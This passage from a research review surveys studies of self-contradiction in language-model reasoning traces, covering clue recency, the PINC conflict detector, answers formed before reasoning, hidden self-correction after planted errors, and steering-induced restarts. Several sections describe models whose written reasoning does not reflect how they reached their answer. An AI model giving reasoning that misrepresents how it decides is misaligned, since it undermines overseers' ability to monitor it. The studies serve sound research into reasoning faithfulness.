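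The calculation uses accuracies averaged over many questions and four models, so these shifts do not give the margin for any single answer. Still, simple addition explains all four results without a step that discards the earlier clue. A fifth condition, with the neutral clue first and the correct clue last, would help decide between addition and a complete override. Addition predicts an accuracy of about 97%, while a complete override predicts about 83%, the same as when the wrong clue comes first.

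This matters for the second link of the hypothesis, that a conflict survives the first answer. If the effects of the clues add together, a statement can still influence what the model writes after a later one overrides it. But the evidence in this case is a written sentence, and we can infer little from its persistence about whether the image or a prior keeps its influence.

### Recency in other experiments

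A text-only experiment also showed a strong preference for later conclusions. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) compared an answer from partway through Qwen3-8B's reasoning with the model's final answer. When the two differed, they asked the model to choose between them. It chose the final answer in 97.7% of cases on MuSR, a set of story-based reasoning problems, and in 95.1% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. When only the intermediate answer was correct, the model chose it in 0.0% of cases on MuSR and 6.7% on MMLU-Pro.

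Shen and Yao removed the labels and balanced the order of the two answers, so position in the prompt can't explain the preference. They attribute it to a bias towards longer reasoning, but the model might also have solved the problem again and reached the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for recency itself because only the order of the sentences changed.

Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues found a related tendency in *ProofTeller*, where they gave nine language models finished proofs and asked for the most important steps. Most models chose steps close to the conclusion, while people chose steps from throughout the proof. This is weaker support because the models had not written the proofs and were not choosing between incompatible statements.

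Later content in a model's context does not always override earlier content. Yang and colleagues found a bias towards the first of several documents in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues showed that a false sentence at the start of a reasoning trace can also determine the answer. Kimi-VL, which Ma and colleagues also tested, adopted the planted sentence in 78.8% of cases on photographs. The two results are compatible if an early claim determines the answer when nothing later in the trace contradicts it. When models adopted the false claim, they almost never noted that it conflicted with the image.

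### Pointing out the conflict

The hint was a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that its clues about a particular object and attribute conflicted and that it would check again, without identifying the correct one. When the wrong clue came last, the hint raised accuracy from 20.9% to 66.6%. When the correct clue came last, accuracy barely changed, so the hint did not simply make the model switch to the other clue.

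Without the hint, accuracy averaged 51.9% across the two orders, about what a model would score by always following the last clue. With the hint, it averaged 74.2%. The models therefore had access to information that favoured the correct clue but mostly did not use it until they were given the hint about the disagreement. Even with the hint, accuracy still differed by 15 percentage points between the two orders.

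Adding the hint to the original traces, without the extra clues, raised accuracy by 9.5 points on average. Stating that the clues disagreed helped more than referring to a particular object. In tests on two models and two benchmarks, asking the model to look at the object again raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, while saying that the clues disagreed, without naming the object, raised it by 6.3 to 8.3 points. The full hint raised it by 9.7 to 13.2 points.

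The information favouring the correct clue could come from the image or from the rest of the trace, which remained in place during these experiments. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B had written both that a street lamp was taller than a traffic light and that the traffic light was higher. After the hint, it cited an earlier sentence that placed the traffic light closer to the camera, inferred that this made the traffic light look larger, and correctly chose the lamp. It could have reasoned this way from the text alone.

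Similar reasoning can also lead the model to rely on the wrong clue. In another trace, the model wrote that a crow was closer to the camera than a car, and later wrote the reverse. After the hint, it chose the car because the car looked larger, although the crow was closer.

### PINC

Ma and colleagues turned the hint into an automatic method called PINC, which stands for pause, inspect, notify and continue:

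1. **Pause.** The model finishes its reasoning trace and answer, but the software holds the answer back.
2. **Inspect.** A small language model called the localizer reads the numbered sentences of the trace and lists any that conflict. A second one, the extractor, reads those sentences and names the object and attribute they disagree about. If the localizer finds no conflict, the software releases the original answer.
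3. **Notify.** If there is a conflict, the software discards the answer and adds the hint to the end of the trace.
4. **Continue.** The original model reasons onwards from the hint and gives a new answer.

Both detector models are versions of Qwen3-4B, and neither takes images as input. Claude Opus 5.5 generated the training data by inventing 1,000 scenes, writing true and false clues about each, and turning them into 8,000 reasoning traces, half of which contained conflicts. The training data also included shuffled and reworded copies to keep the detector from relying on a clue's position or phrasing. Without the shuffled copies, the false alarm rate on the test set rose from 4.8% to 11.7%.

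Among the 800 real traces that the annotators had checked, the detector flagged 92.5% of those with conflicts and 7.3% of those without. Since 42% of the traces contained a conflict, about 90% of the traces it flagged did contain one. Its rate of false alarms was highest on explicit revisions, where it flagged 8 of 43 traces that contained no conflict. Even a detector trained specifically to find contradictions therefore still has difficulty distinguishing them from corrections.

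For the main test, the four models wrote new traces for every question. PINC raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 67.0%. It changed 5.4% of all answers from wrong to right and 1.3% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose 8.4 points on questions whose earlier trace contained a conflict and 1.2 points on the rest.

PINC increased generated tokens by 8.6% to 13.0% and added 1.9 to 3.4 seconds per question. Generating three traces and taking the majority answer raised accuracy by only 1.6 points and used about three times the original generation compute. Telling the model to check for conflicts after every trace raised accuracy by 0.3 points, because losses on some questions nearly cancelled gains on others.

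PINC also helped with videos, though less. It raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across three video benchmarks and two models, without retraining the detector.

The method often fails even when the detector works. An annotator examined 200 traces in which the detector had reported a conflict and the answer was still wrong after the hint. In 89 of them, the model compared the two clues and kept the wrong one. In another 34, both clues were wrong. Only 16 of the failures were due to detector errors.

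### Using contradictions to flag errors

In the same data, Qwen3-VL-8B was less accurate on questions where its original reasoning had contained contradictions. On CV-Bench, its original traces contained conflicts on 876 of 2,638 questions, or 33%. When the model answered all the questions again without PINC, it scored 65.8% on those 876, 90.5% on the others and 82.3% overall.

These error rates imply about 300 errors on the 876 questions with conflicts (876 × 0.342) and 167 on the other 1,762 (1,762 × 0.095). Flagging the questions with conflicts would therefore catch 64% of the errors (300 of 467), and 34% of the flagged questions would have errors. Flagging a third of the questions at random would catch a third of the errors, and 18% of the flagged questions would have errors.

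The same calculation gives weaker results on two of the other benchmarks. NaturalBench is not included because it counts an answer as correct only if the model also answers three related questions correctly.

| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Errors caught | Flags that are right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 33% | 64% | 34% | 0.69 |
| TallyQA | 43% | 63% | 38% | 0.64 |
| BLINK | 55% | 64% | 45% | 0.58 |

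The share of errors caught is nearly constant, but catching that share on BLINK requires flagging more than half of the questions, so the flag is only slightly better than chance there. A higher share of correct flags on BLINK doesn't mean the flag is a better warning, because the model makes more errors there.

These figures describe questions rather than individual responses. Ma and colleagues grouped the questions by their first trace, then measured accuracy on new traces. In the new traces, the detector reported a conflict on 76.8% of the questions with an earlier conflict and on 16.7% of the rest. A manual check of 200 reports from each group found that 196 were right in the first group and 123 in the second. The contradictions are therefore partly a stable feature of a question and a model, although difficult pictures could explain this stability as easily as two competing sources could.

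A contradiction may reflect the difficulty of the question more than the quality of the particular response. Averaged over models and benchmarks, the original traces with conflicts led to correct answers 51.2% of the time, and new traces for the same questions 52.0% of the time, although the detector reported no conflict in about 23% of the new traces. If responses without a reported conflict were 20 points more accurate than contradictory ones, the new traces should have scored nearly 5 points higher than the originals, not 0.8. This comparison is indirect because it assumes that contradictory traces were equally accurate both times, but it suggests that much of the link between contradictions and wrong answers comes from the difficulty of the question.

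### Where the two clues come from

Ma and colleagues defined a look by the text of the trace and did not measure anything inside the models, such as whether they attended to the image again. Their results therefore can't show that one clue came from the image and the other from a prior. Both might come from unreliable readings of the image, or the later one might follow from something the model had already written.

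Priors are also unlikely to explain the wrong clues in many of these questions. A prior favors a parrot on a pirate's shoulder, but there is little reason for one to favor a beach sign that points left over one that points right. Researchers could test how often priors are involved by asking each question without the picture and checking whether the model's answer matches the wrong clue.

A model's statement that it is checking an image again is weak evidence that it has done so. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one picture, then replaced it with a similar picture that had a different correct answer and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the trace. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking answered 84.9% of questions correctly when given only the new picture, but 36.6% after the replacement. Accuracy fell by about 40 points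 each for the thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL, which Ma and colleagues also used.

The models could still read the new image. When the user sent a separate message asking Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to check, its accuracy recovered from 36.6% to 67.5%. In one of its middle layers, attention to the image rose about half as much after the sentence in the trace as after the user's message.

Low attention to the image is probably only part of the explanation. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention to image tokens, the model's accuracy rose to 54.8%. But Lyu and colleagues found that doubling it in two other models changed recovery from a planted false sentence by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. Traces that adopted the false sentence also had at least 74% as much attention on the image as traces that recovered. A model can therefore attend to the right part of a picture and still answer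 from the text.

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the earlier text have this influence. They gave each of 16 models its own reasoning about one picture, then asked it to reconsider the question with a similar picture. Removing the observations and deductions from the old reasoning strongly shifted the models' preference towards the answer supported by the new picture. Removing only the old final answer had less than a twentieth of that effect on average. A later clue may therefore be a conclusion from earlier descriptions even when it is worded as a new observation.

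Their next experiment gives some of the best evidence that a conflict can persist after a model has answered. They selected cases in which a model had corrected itself and given the new picture's answer. They then deleted the parts of its latest response that supported this answer and let it continue. The old answer returned in 69.0% of cases, compared with 7.2% when the old reasoning had never been in the prompt. The old text could therefore still determine the answer after the model had apparently corrected itself. This supports the second link of the hypothesis for a conflict between an image and the model's earlier text, though this conflict existed only because the researchers had changed the picture.

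Fan and colleagues also blocked five models from attending to the old reasoning while they worked out a new answer. The models then gave the old answer 3.7% of the time, down from 39.2%, and the answer that matched the new picture 53.6% of the time, up from 35.3%. Researchers could use the same intervention to study contradictions that models write unprompted. If a model still wrote that the signs pointed right when it could not attend to its earlier reasoning, that claim would have to come from the image or a prior. If it wrote "left" instead, the earlier text would be the more likely cause of the contradiction.

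## Written reasoning that contradicts the final answer

A model's final answer can also contradict its written reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give an example from a test of common sense. A model was asked what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. It wrote that murder does not prevent a person from going to jail but probably causes it, dismissed some of the other options, and then chose "go to jail".

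One explanation is that the model had selected an answer before it wrote any reasoning. The answer would then come from parametric memory, and the written argument would be a second source of evidence that supported a different answer but had less influence on the output.

### Answers that models form in advance

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the residual stream at the colon. They averaged the activations for questions a model went on to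 answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its activation aligned with this difference.

The best layer's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every model for anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. Written reasoning helped most on the logic questions, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%. The lower AUROC on logic suggests that models worked out many of those answers while writing.

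Decoding an answer early does not prove that the model's answer is already fixed. With the logit lens, the direction for anachronisms pointed towards words such as "impossible". A model may represent something in the sentence as impossible before its answer is fixed.

Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. This shows only that the models could do without the reasoning. Cox and colleagues treat it as direct evidence that the answer came first, but the models could also have computed the answer at the last moment. On the logic questions, Qwen 2.5 3B changed none of its 50 answers, even though the probe had predicted its answers on that task with an AUROC of only 0.69.

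In a substitution test, GPT-5 made small edits to the models' reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. Models changed their answers in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms, but in only 10% to 38% on social behaviour. If the edits worked as intended, the reasoning supported the opposite answer in the 22% to 90% of responses that kept their original answer. The models had not written the misleading reasoning themselves, so these rates don't apply to ordinary responses.

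### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues then added a multiple of the yes-or-no direction to the activations at every token after the prompt, to push correct answers towards the opposite. In every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding random directions of the same size. With random directions, the flip rate levelled off at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

Some of the steered models invented a premise to support the new answer. One justified a sentence about Lionel Messi by stating that he is a basketball player. Others stated true premises and then gave an answer that contradicted them. One model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stand, repeated this, and then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. Another correctly worked out that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted that it was the newest of the three.

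GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 flipped responses. It labeled 47 as having false premises and an answer that followed from them, 40 as having true premises and an answer that did not follow, and 108 as having both faults. When it classified the sample again, it gave the same label in 81.5% of cases.

This comes close to testing the third link of the hypothesis, that a surviving conflict causes the incompatible statement, because strengthening one internal signal produced contradictions. But the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have forced that answer directly. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins. The method also barely worked on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model they tested. Early activations predicted its answers well only for anachronisms, and even there steering had little effect.

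### Confidence that does not grow

Gai and colleagues measured early commitment from behaviour. They cut off each response at eleven points, from before the reasoning to its end, and at each point asked several times for an immediate answer. They recorded how often these answers matched the final one, and called a response "prematurely confident" if the rank correlation between the match rate and the position in the reasoning was below 0.4. The label is imprecise because a rank correlation measures whether confidence rises, not how high it starts. High confidence from the start may also just mean the question was easy.

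Another model, o3-mini, checked the reasoning of two 32-billion-parameter models for flaws. On common-sense questions, prematurely confident responses averaged 0.47 flaws, compared with 0.17 for the others. The difference was much smaller on graduate-level science (2.78 compared with 2.50) and on MuSR's story problems (1.14 compared with 1.05). On MuSR, it reversed at some other cut-offs.

The most common flaw was the "wrong conclusion", which Gai and colleagues define as a final answer that contradicts the model's own reasoning. Their counts must include more than final answers, because prematurely confident responses to questions from the American law school admission test averaged 2.43 wrong conclusions each, and a response has only one final answer. The instructions to o3-mini defined the flaw more broadly, as any conclusion that did not follow from the evidence presented.

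Their main example is also doubtful. The model had to identify an idea that James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. It wrote that he would probably favour a "control model" and answered "manual". The researchers call this a contradiction, but the answer fits that sentence, because an idea James favours is unlikely to be one he dislikes. At every cut-off point, at least 92% of the model's immediate answers were "manual", so it clearly committed to its answer early, but it didn't clearly contradict itself. The contradiction is clear in the murder example, but the researchers don't report how the model's confidence developed there.

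A training experiment by Gai and colleagues gives a better example of reasoning that has little to do with the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. Some versions learned to write an equation with almost no reasoning. When the researchers asked one of these to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems with 169 flaws in total, while a version that had kept reasoning solved 98 with 2 flaws. Asked to make 4 from four ones, the first version wrote that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 but answered (1 + 0) + (1 + 1), which is 3.

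Penalising early confidence during training reduced the share of flawed responses on harder puzzles from 93.5% to 45.5%. However, the reward also gave credit for reaching the correct answer partway through, and the flaws included arithmetic mistakes, so the drop is only weak evidence that early commitment causes contradictions.

### Training that rewards only the answer

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRubric*, measured contradictions that vision-language models wrote unprompted. Without knowing the correct answer, a judge checked whether the conclusion implied by a model's reasoning matched its stated answer. Counting correct answers only when the two matched lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 1.15 to 5.55 percentage points across eleven models.

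Training that rewarded only the final answer raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 49.0% to 53.8%, but it also raised the share of questions the model answered correctly with conflicting reasoning, from 3.8% to 6.7%. About one in eight of its correct answers then conflicted with its reasoning, up from one in thirteen. When Jia and colleagues also rewarded the model for following a checklist of reasoning steps, accuracy reached 55.3% and the share of questions with a correct answer but conflicting reasoning fell to 2.0%. Wang and colleagues saw a much smaller rise in contradictions after similar answer-only training, but they graded only the final response.

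A correct answer that conflicts with the reasoning may be a lucky guess, which Jia and colleagues consider likely on multiple-choice questions, so it does not prove that the model had better evidence elsewhere.

### When a document contradicts the trace

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, controlled both the reasoning trace and the supporting document. They took questions with short supporting documents and made a second version of each document in which a false answer replaced the true one. One edited document gave the comedian Jimmy Fallon a different birthplace. A model wrote one reasoning trace from each version. The researchers then paired each trace with each document and asked for a final answer. In two of the four pairings, the trace and the document supported different answers.

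They asked the model for the answer in two ways. In *continuation*, the document came first, the trace filled the model's own reasoning block, and the answer followed immediately. In a *separate request*, the trace was part of the user's message, the document came last, and the model did no further reasoning. The table shows how often the answer followed the document when it conflicted with the trace, including for two variants of the separate request. The questions come from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from two passages.

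| Model | Continuation | Separate request, trace last | Separate request, document last | Document last, trace labelled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% | 66.2% |

In continuation, the models usually repeated the trace's conclusion, so their answers matched their reasoning but were wrong according to the document. In the remaining 14% to 24% of cases, they followed the document and contradicted the trace.

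The document caused these contradictions, because the trace was the same as when it was paired with its original document. Memory of the true answer cannot explain all of them. When the trace gave the true answer and the document gave the false one, the three models still gave the document's answer in 6% to 16% of continuations across HotpotQA and a second set of questions. This is good evidence for the third link, but the case is artificial because the researchers created the conflict by swapping the document after the model finished reasoning. In ordinary use, a model has the same document throughout.

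For Gemma and Qwen, order explains most of the difference between the two ways of asking. Both models followed the document far less often when the trace came last, which resembles the effect Ma and colleagues found for the last visual clue in a trace. Order mattered much less for gpt-oss-20b.

The last line of a trace had most of the influence. On the original, unedited questions, two Qwen3 models did almost as well with that line alone as with the full trace. Fan and colleagues had found that an old final answer matters much less than the reasoning behind it, but their models reasoned again before answering. Li and colleagues asked for an immediate answer, typically four or five tokens long, which left no room to reason and made a finished conclusion more useful.

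How much a model benefits from its reasoning trace does not indicate whether it will follow the trace or a document when the two conflict. When HotpotQA documents agreed with the trace, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 4.7 points under both methods. When they conflicted, the model followed the document 24% of the time under one method and 78% under the other.

### Consistency with an earlier conclusion

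The continuation results show that the model strongly tends to agree with what it has already written. Zhang and colleagues described one form of this in 2023 as snowballing hallucinations, in which an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims. The invented premise about Messi is similar, except that the steered model was supporting an answer it had not yet written.

This pull does not seem to require the model to recognise the text as its own. Labelling the trace as the model's earlier reasoning made all three models slightly more likely to follow the document. Jeripity Venkata's less controlled comparison had suggested the opposite effect for GPT-5.5.

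Li and colleagues instructed Qwen3-14B to compare the trace with the document and follow the document if the two conflicted. The model followed the document in 12.9% of conflicts, slightly less often than without the instruction. When the researchers instead had it reason afresh, with the old trace supplied as notes that might be wrong, it followed the document 86.6% of the time. This second approach nearly doubled the amount of text the model had to generate.

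### Right answers after a planted error

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues found in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that models can abandon their written reasoning without mentioning it. They planted an arithmetic error at the start of a reasoning trace and let the model continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text adds 3 and 4 to get 6. DeepSeek-R1-32B then calculated that 10 eggs were left and concluded in its trace that Janet makes $20. In its final response, it added 3 and 4 to get 7 and gave the correct answer, $18, without mentioning the earlier figure.

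GSM8K-Error is a version of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with planted errors. Three R1 models gave the correct answer in 55% to 78% of cases even though the trace ended in a wrong conclusion. They corrected the error in the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected the error in the trace in 42.7% of cases and only in the answer in 20.1%. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, the R1 models corrected the error only in the answer in 41% to 59% of cases.

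Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction. To test whether the models had memorised the answers, they had GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new numbers and settings. Hidden corrections still occurred in 49% to 72% of cases. They also tried several changes to the original procedure. The table shows how often each model gave a correct answer after a trace that was still wrong.

| Model | Original procedure | Question hidden | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" | Trace ends at the error |
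|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 80.5% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.4% | 31.6% | 67.3% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 62.0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 66.8% | 62.6% | 80.1% |

Here the answer is correct despite the contradiction because the model's ability to add is more reliable than the sentence the researchers planted. An answer consistent with that sentence would have been wrong. In the murder example, the reasoning was right and the answer was wrong. A contradiction alone therefore doesn't show whether to believe the reasoning or the answer.

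Hidden corrections are rare when models make their own mistakes. Without planted errors, 0.2% to 1.9% of GSM8K responses had a wrong trace and a correct answer. Even among traces that ended in a wrong conclusion, about 5% to 11% led to a correct answer. A likely reason is that these models would hardly ever make a mistake like the planted 3 + 4 = 6 themselves. Their own errors tend to come on steps that are hard for them, and a second attempt may fail in the same way.

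### Detecting the error or calculating again

Phan and colleagues propose that the models detect the planted error internally and correct it without saying so. To find a signal of this, they averaged activations over correct final answers that followed corrupted traces, and subtracted the average for those that followed sound traces. Under the logit lens, this "critique vector" corresponded to words such as "wait", "nope" and "wrongly". Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K-Error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector also helped all four models find mistakes in solutions written by others.

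The vector clearly affects how well models handle errors, but it is weaker evidence of how hidden corrections happen. The researchers took it from the words of the final answer, which in the corrected runs already disagreed with the trace. It may therefore represent the written disagreement rather than the error detection that led to it. The accuracy figures also combine open and hidden corrections.

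A probe trained on the same two groups separated them almost perfectly, but it also classified 64% to 68% of the runs in which the model never recovered as recoveries. Phan and colleagues compare this with the 50% expected from guessing, but the figure should be near zero if the probe specifically detected recovery. A new probe, trained to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K. Those two groups also differed in whether their answers were correct, so the new probe may have detected correctness instead of recovery.

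A simpler explanation is that the model solved the problem again while writing its final response. In the egg example, it wrote out the whole calculation, so it could have reached 7 without noticing the 6. Phan and colleagues argue against this because corrections continued when they hid the question. But the trace repeats the numbers needed to solve the problem, so a model could still recalculate the answer.

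Recalculation would also explain why these results differ so much from those of Li and colleagues, whose models followed the trace in most continuations. Those models had to answer in a few words, and Qwen3-14B mostly stopped giving the old conclusion once it could reason again. The tasks also differed, and adding small numbers is easier than combining facts from several passages.

Researchers could test this by making the R1 models give only a number after the planted error. If hidden corrections mostly disappeared, the models had probably been recalculating. If they continued, the models might have detected the error or might have had the answer from the start. Applying the probe of Cox and colleagues before the planted sentence would help separate the two. They developed it for yes-or-no questions, so it would need adapting to numerical answers.

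## Responses that correct themselves midway

The R1 models that Phan and colleagues tested usually corrected a planted error without mentioning it. Other responses contain an explicit revision, with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right". Explicit revisions are fairly uncommon, at least in reasoning about images, but their causes are better understood than those of uncorrected contradictions. The word "wait" marks the point of reversal, so researchers can change the activations just before it and see whether the reversal still happens.

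### Pushing a model off topic

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) created a conflict inside the model instead of in its prompt. They asked Llama-3.3-70B and four smaller models 38 how-to questions and steered each response towards an unrelated topic. The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features called latents. Some latents correspond to recognisable topics, and adding a latent's direction to the residual stream pushes the text towards its topic. The researchers added the direction at every token of the response, at a strength set so that a model's first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100 on average.

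In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. The model began by discussing standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, although it included a stray reference to Snell's law, which is from optics. The score rose from 0 to 75.

The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each response into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. In the table, a restart counts as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first.

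| Condition | Responses with a restart | Responses with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Same, told to stop if it goes off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Same, 26 selected latents removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Same, 26 random latents removed | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Four smaller models, steered | at most 1.2% | below 1% |
| All models, no steering | 0% | 0% |

The researchers introduced the disturbance themselves, so they knew it was there, whereas GPT-5 had to infer conflicts from the text when it labelled them for Tang and colleagues. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart, so the steering must have caused the restarts, directly or indirectly. A probe signal that accompanies contradictory text is weaker evidence, because the text may be causing the signal.

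Steering differs from ordinary evidence, however. A document that names London as the capital of France supports an answer to the question, whereas steering a model towards body positions doesn't support any answer to a question about probability. Steering also stays equally strong whatever the model writes. The experiment's design therefore keeps the conflict going after the first statement, so it can't show whether ordinary conflicts also persist. Steering may also put the activations into states that no prompt would produce.

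Restarts are a poor measure of the amount of conflict. Steering disturbed every steered response, but 92.6% of Llama-3.3-70B's responses never started over. Adding one sentence that told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate more than fourfold.

The smaller models were Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Some of them may have returned to the topic without saying so, and the judge did not count those cases. Size is only one possible reason for the gap, because the models also differ in architecture and training. McKenzie and colleagues also steered the largest model at a relatively early layer because it gave clearer results.

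The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on invented responses in which a model strayed, acknowledged it and recovered. The fine-tuned model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise.

### What sets off the restart

Steering might cause a restart because the model detects the disturbance in its own activations, or because the steering produces off-topic text that conflicts with the question. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses at the start of new responses and let Llama-3.3-70B continue without steering. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart.

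In matched runs with steering left on, the model started over in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts helped. The difference in restart rates is partly due to selection, because the researchers needed prompts that had produced long off-topic passages, which excluded responses that corrected themselves early.

The unsteered runs are more relevant to ordinary contradictions than the steered ones. In the unsteered runs, two ordinary sources of evidence, the question and the text already in the response, support different continuations, and the later text sometimes rejects the earlier text. This supports the third link of the hypothesis for explicit revisions, because the conflict leads to the reversal, but roughly nine in ten of these responses contained no restart.

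McKenzie and colleagues then asked whether anything besides recent text helps the model stay on topic after a restart. They scored the relevance of text written under steering in three conditions. The average score was 8.7 with no special context, 30.4 when the text followed an on-topic passage from an unsteered response, and 54.5 when it followed one of the model's own restarts. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. They suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism.

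Selection could also explain some of the remaining half. The researchers counted an episode only if the last attempt scored higher than the first, so the third condition consists of successful recoveries. The other two conditions had no such filter.

### Latents before and after the correction

To find latents involved in restarts, the researchers compared Llama-3.3-70B's activations on answers paired with the right question and on answers paired with the wrong one, which gave them 26 candidates. In 146 successful corrections, these latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in responses that were right from the start. After the correction, they were still 2.1 times as active. A second group of latents, chosen because their labels mentioned things like mistakes and apologies, had low activity during most of the off-topic passage. Their activity rose as the correction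 approached and peaked shortly after it began.

The first result doesn't show that those 26 latents detect a problem, because the responses used for comparison contained no off-topic passage. Steered responses that went off topic and never returned would have been a better baseline.

Ablation is a more direct test. Removing the 26 latents lowered the restart rate by a quarter, while removing random latents with similar activity did not. The selected latents therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts don't depend on them.

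A check on 20 new prompts is too small to add much. When the researchers removed all 26 latents, the rate of successful restarts fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of three responses out of about 240 per condition. The rate also fell when they removed only the latents that are more active on off-topic text, and when they removed only those that are less active on it. If both effects are real, the latents do more than detect off-topic text.

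### Features that promote or suppress "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at the same moment in ordinary reasoning traces, without planting a conflict. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that they trained on this model and its base version together. It gave them 32,768 features. At the position just before a trace's first "wait", they estimated what each feature contributed to the word:

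contribution of a feature = P(wait) − P(wait with that feature set to zero)

The feature promotes words with positive values and suppresses words with negative values. The researchers examined the 50 highest and 50 lowest values.

The promoting features were mostly active where the model backtracked or checked its work. The suppressing features were more varied, with some active when the model was finishing its reasoning and others when it was starting again from an earlier step. The researchers then steered the model with these features while it looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. One suppressing feature made it write that it should go back to its initial approach, and another made it repeat "I don't know".

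A model can therefore reverse direction through features that make "wait" less likely. The word also appears without a reversal, as in the unsteered trace for the same problem, where the model writes "wait", checks whether three odd primes could work, and confirms that one of the primes must be 2. Counting "wait" would miss some revisions and include many sentences that contain no revision.

Some steering results don't match the features' labels. Adding the promoting features slightly delayed the next "wait" on average, which Troitskii and colleagues attribute to steering too strongly. They also steered the first 100 tokens of answers to 100 problems from MATH500, on which the model's accuracy without steering was 81%. With three suppressing features, accuracy was 79% to 84%, too close to 81% to be meaningful. With a promoting feature, accuracy fell to 61% and the typical response grew by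 45%. The same feature had made the model bring up irrelevant information in the prime-number problem.

The method ranks features only by their effect on the probability of "wait", so none of this connects the word to a conflict between evidence sources.

### How training and one added word affect corrections

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. The model pointed out the error and gave the right answer when the error was in the user's message, but when the same words began its own response, it stopped there without correcting them.

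Tsui measured the difference with a quantity called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn)

The self-correction blind spot, a model's failure to correct errors in its own turn that it knows enough to correct, averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. The tests ranged from trivial questions to worked mathematics problems with a planted or model-written mistake. The models did sometimes recover, both openly and silently, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for models of this type.

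Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows accuracy when the error is in the model's turn, averaged over the three test sets. The reasoning version is either a separate model or the same model in thinking mode.

| Model | No added word | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
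| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

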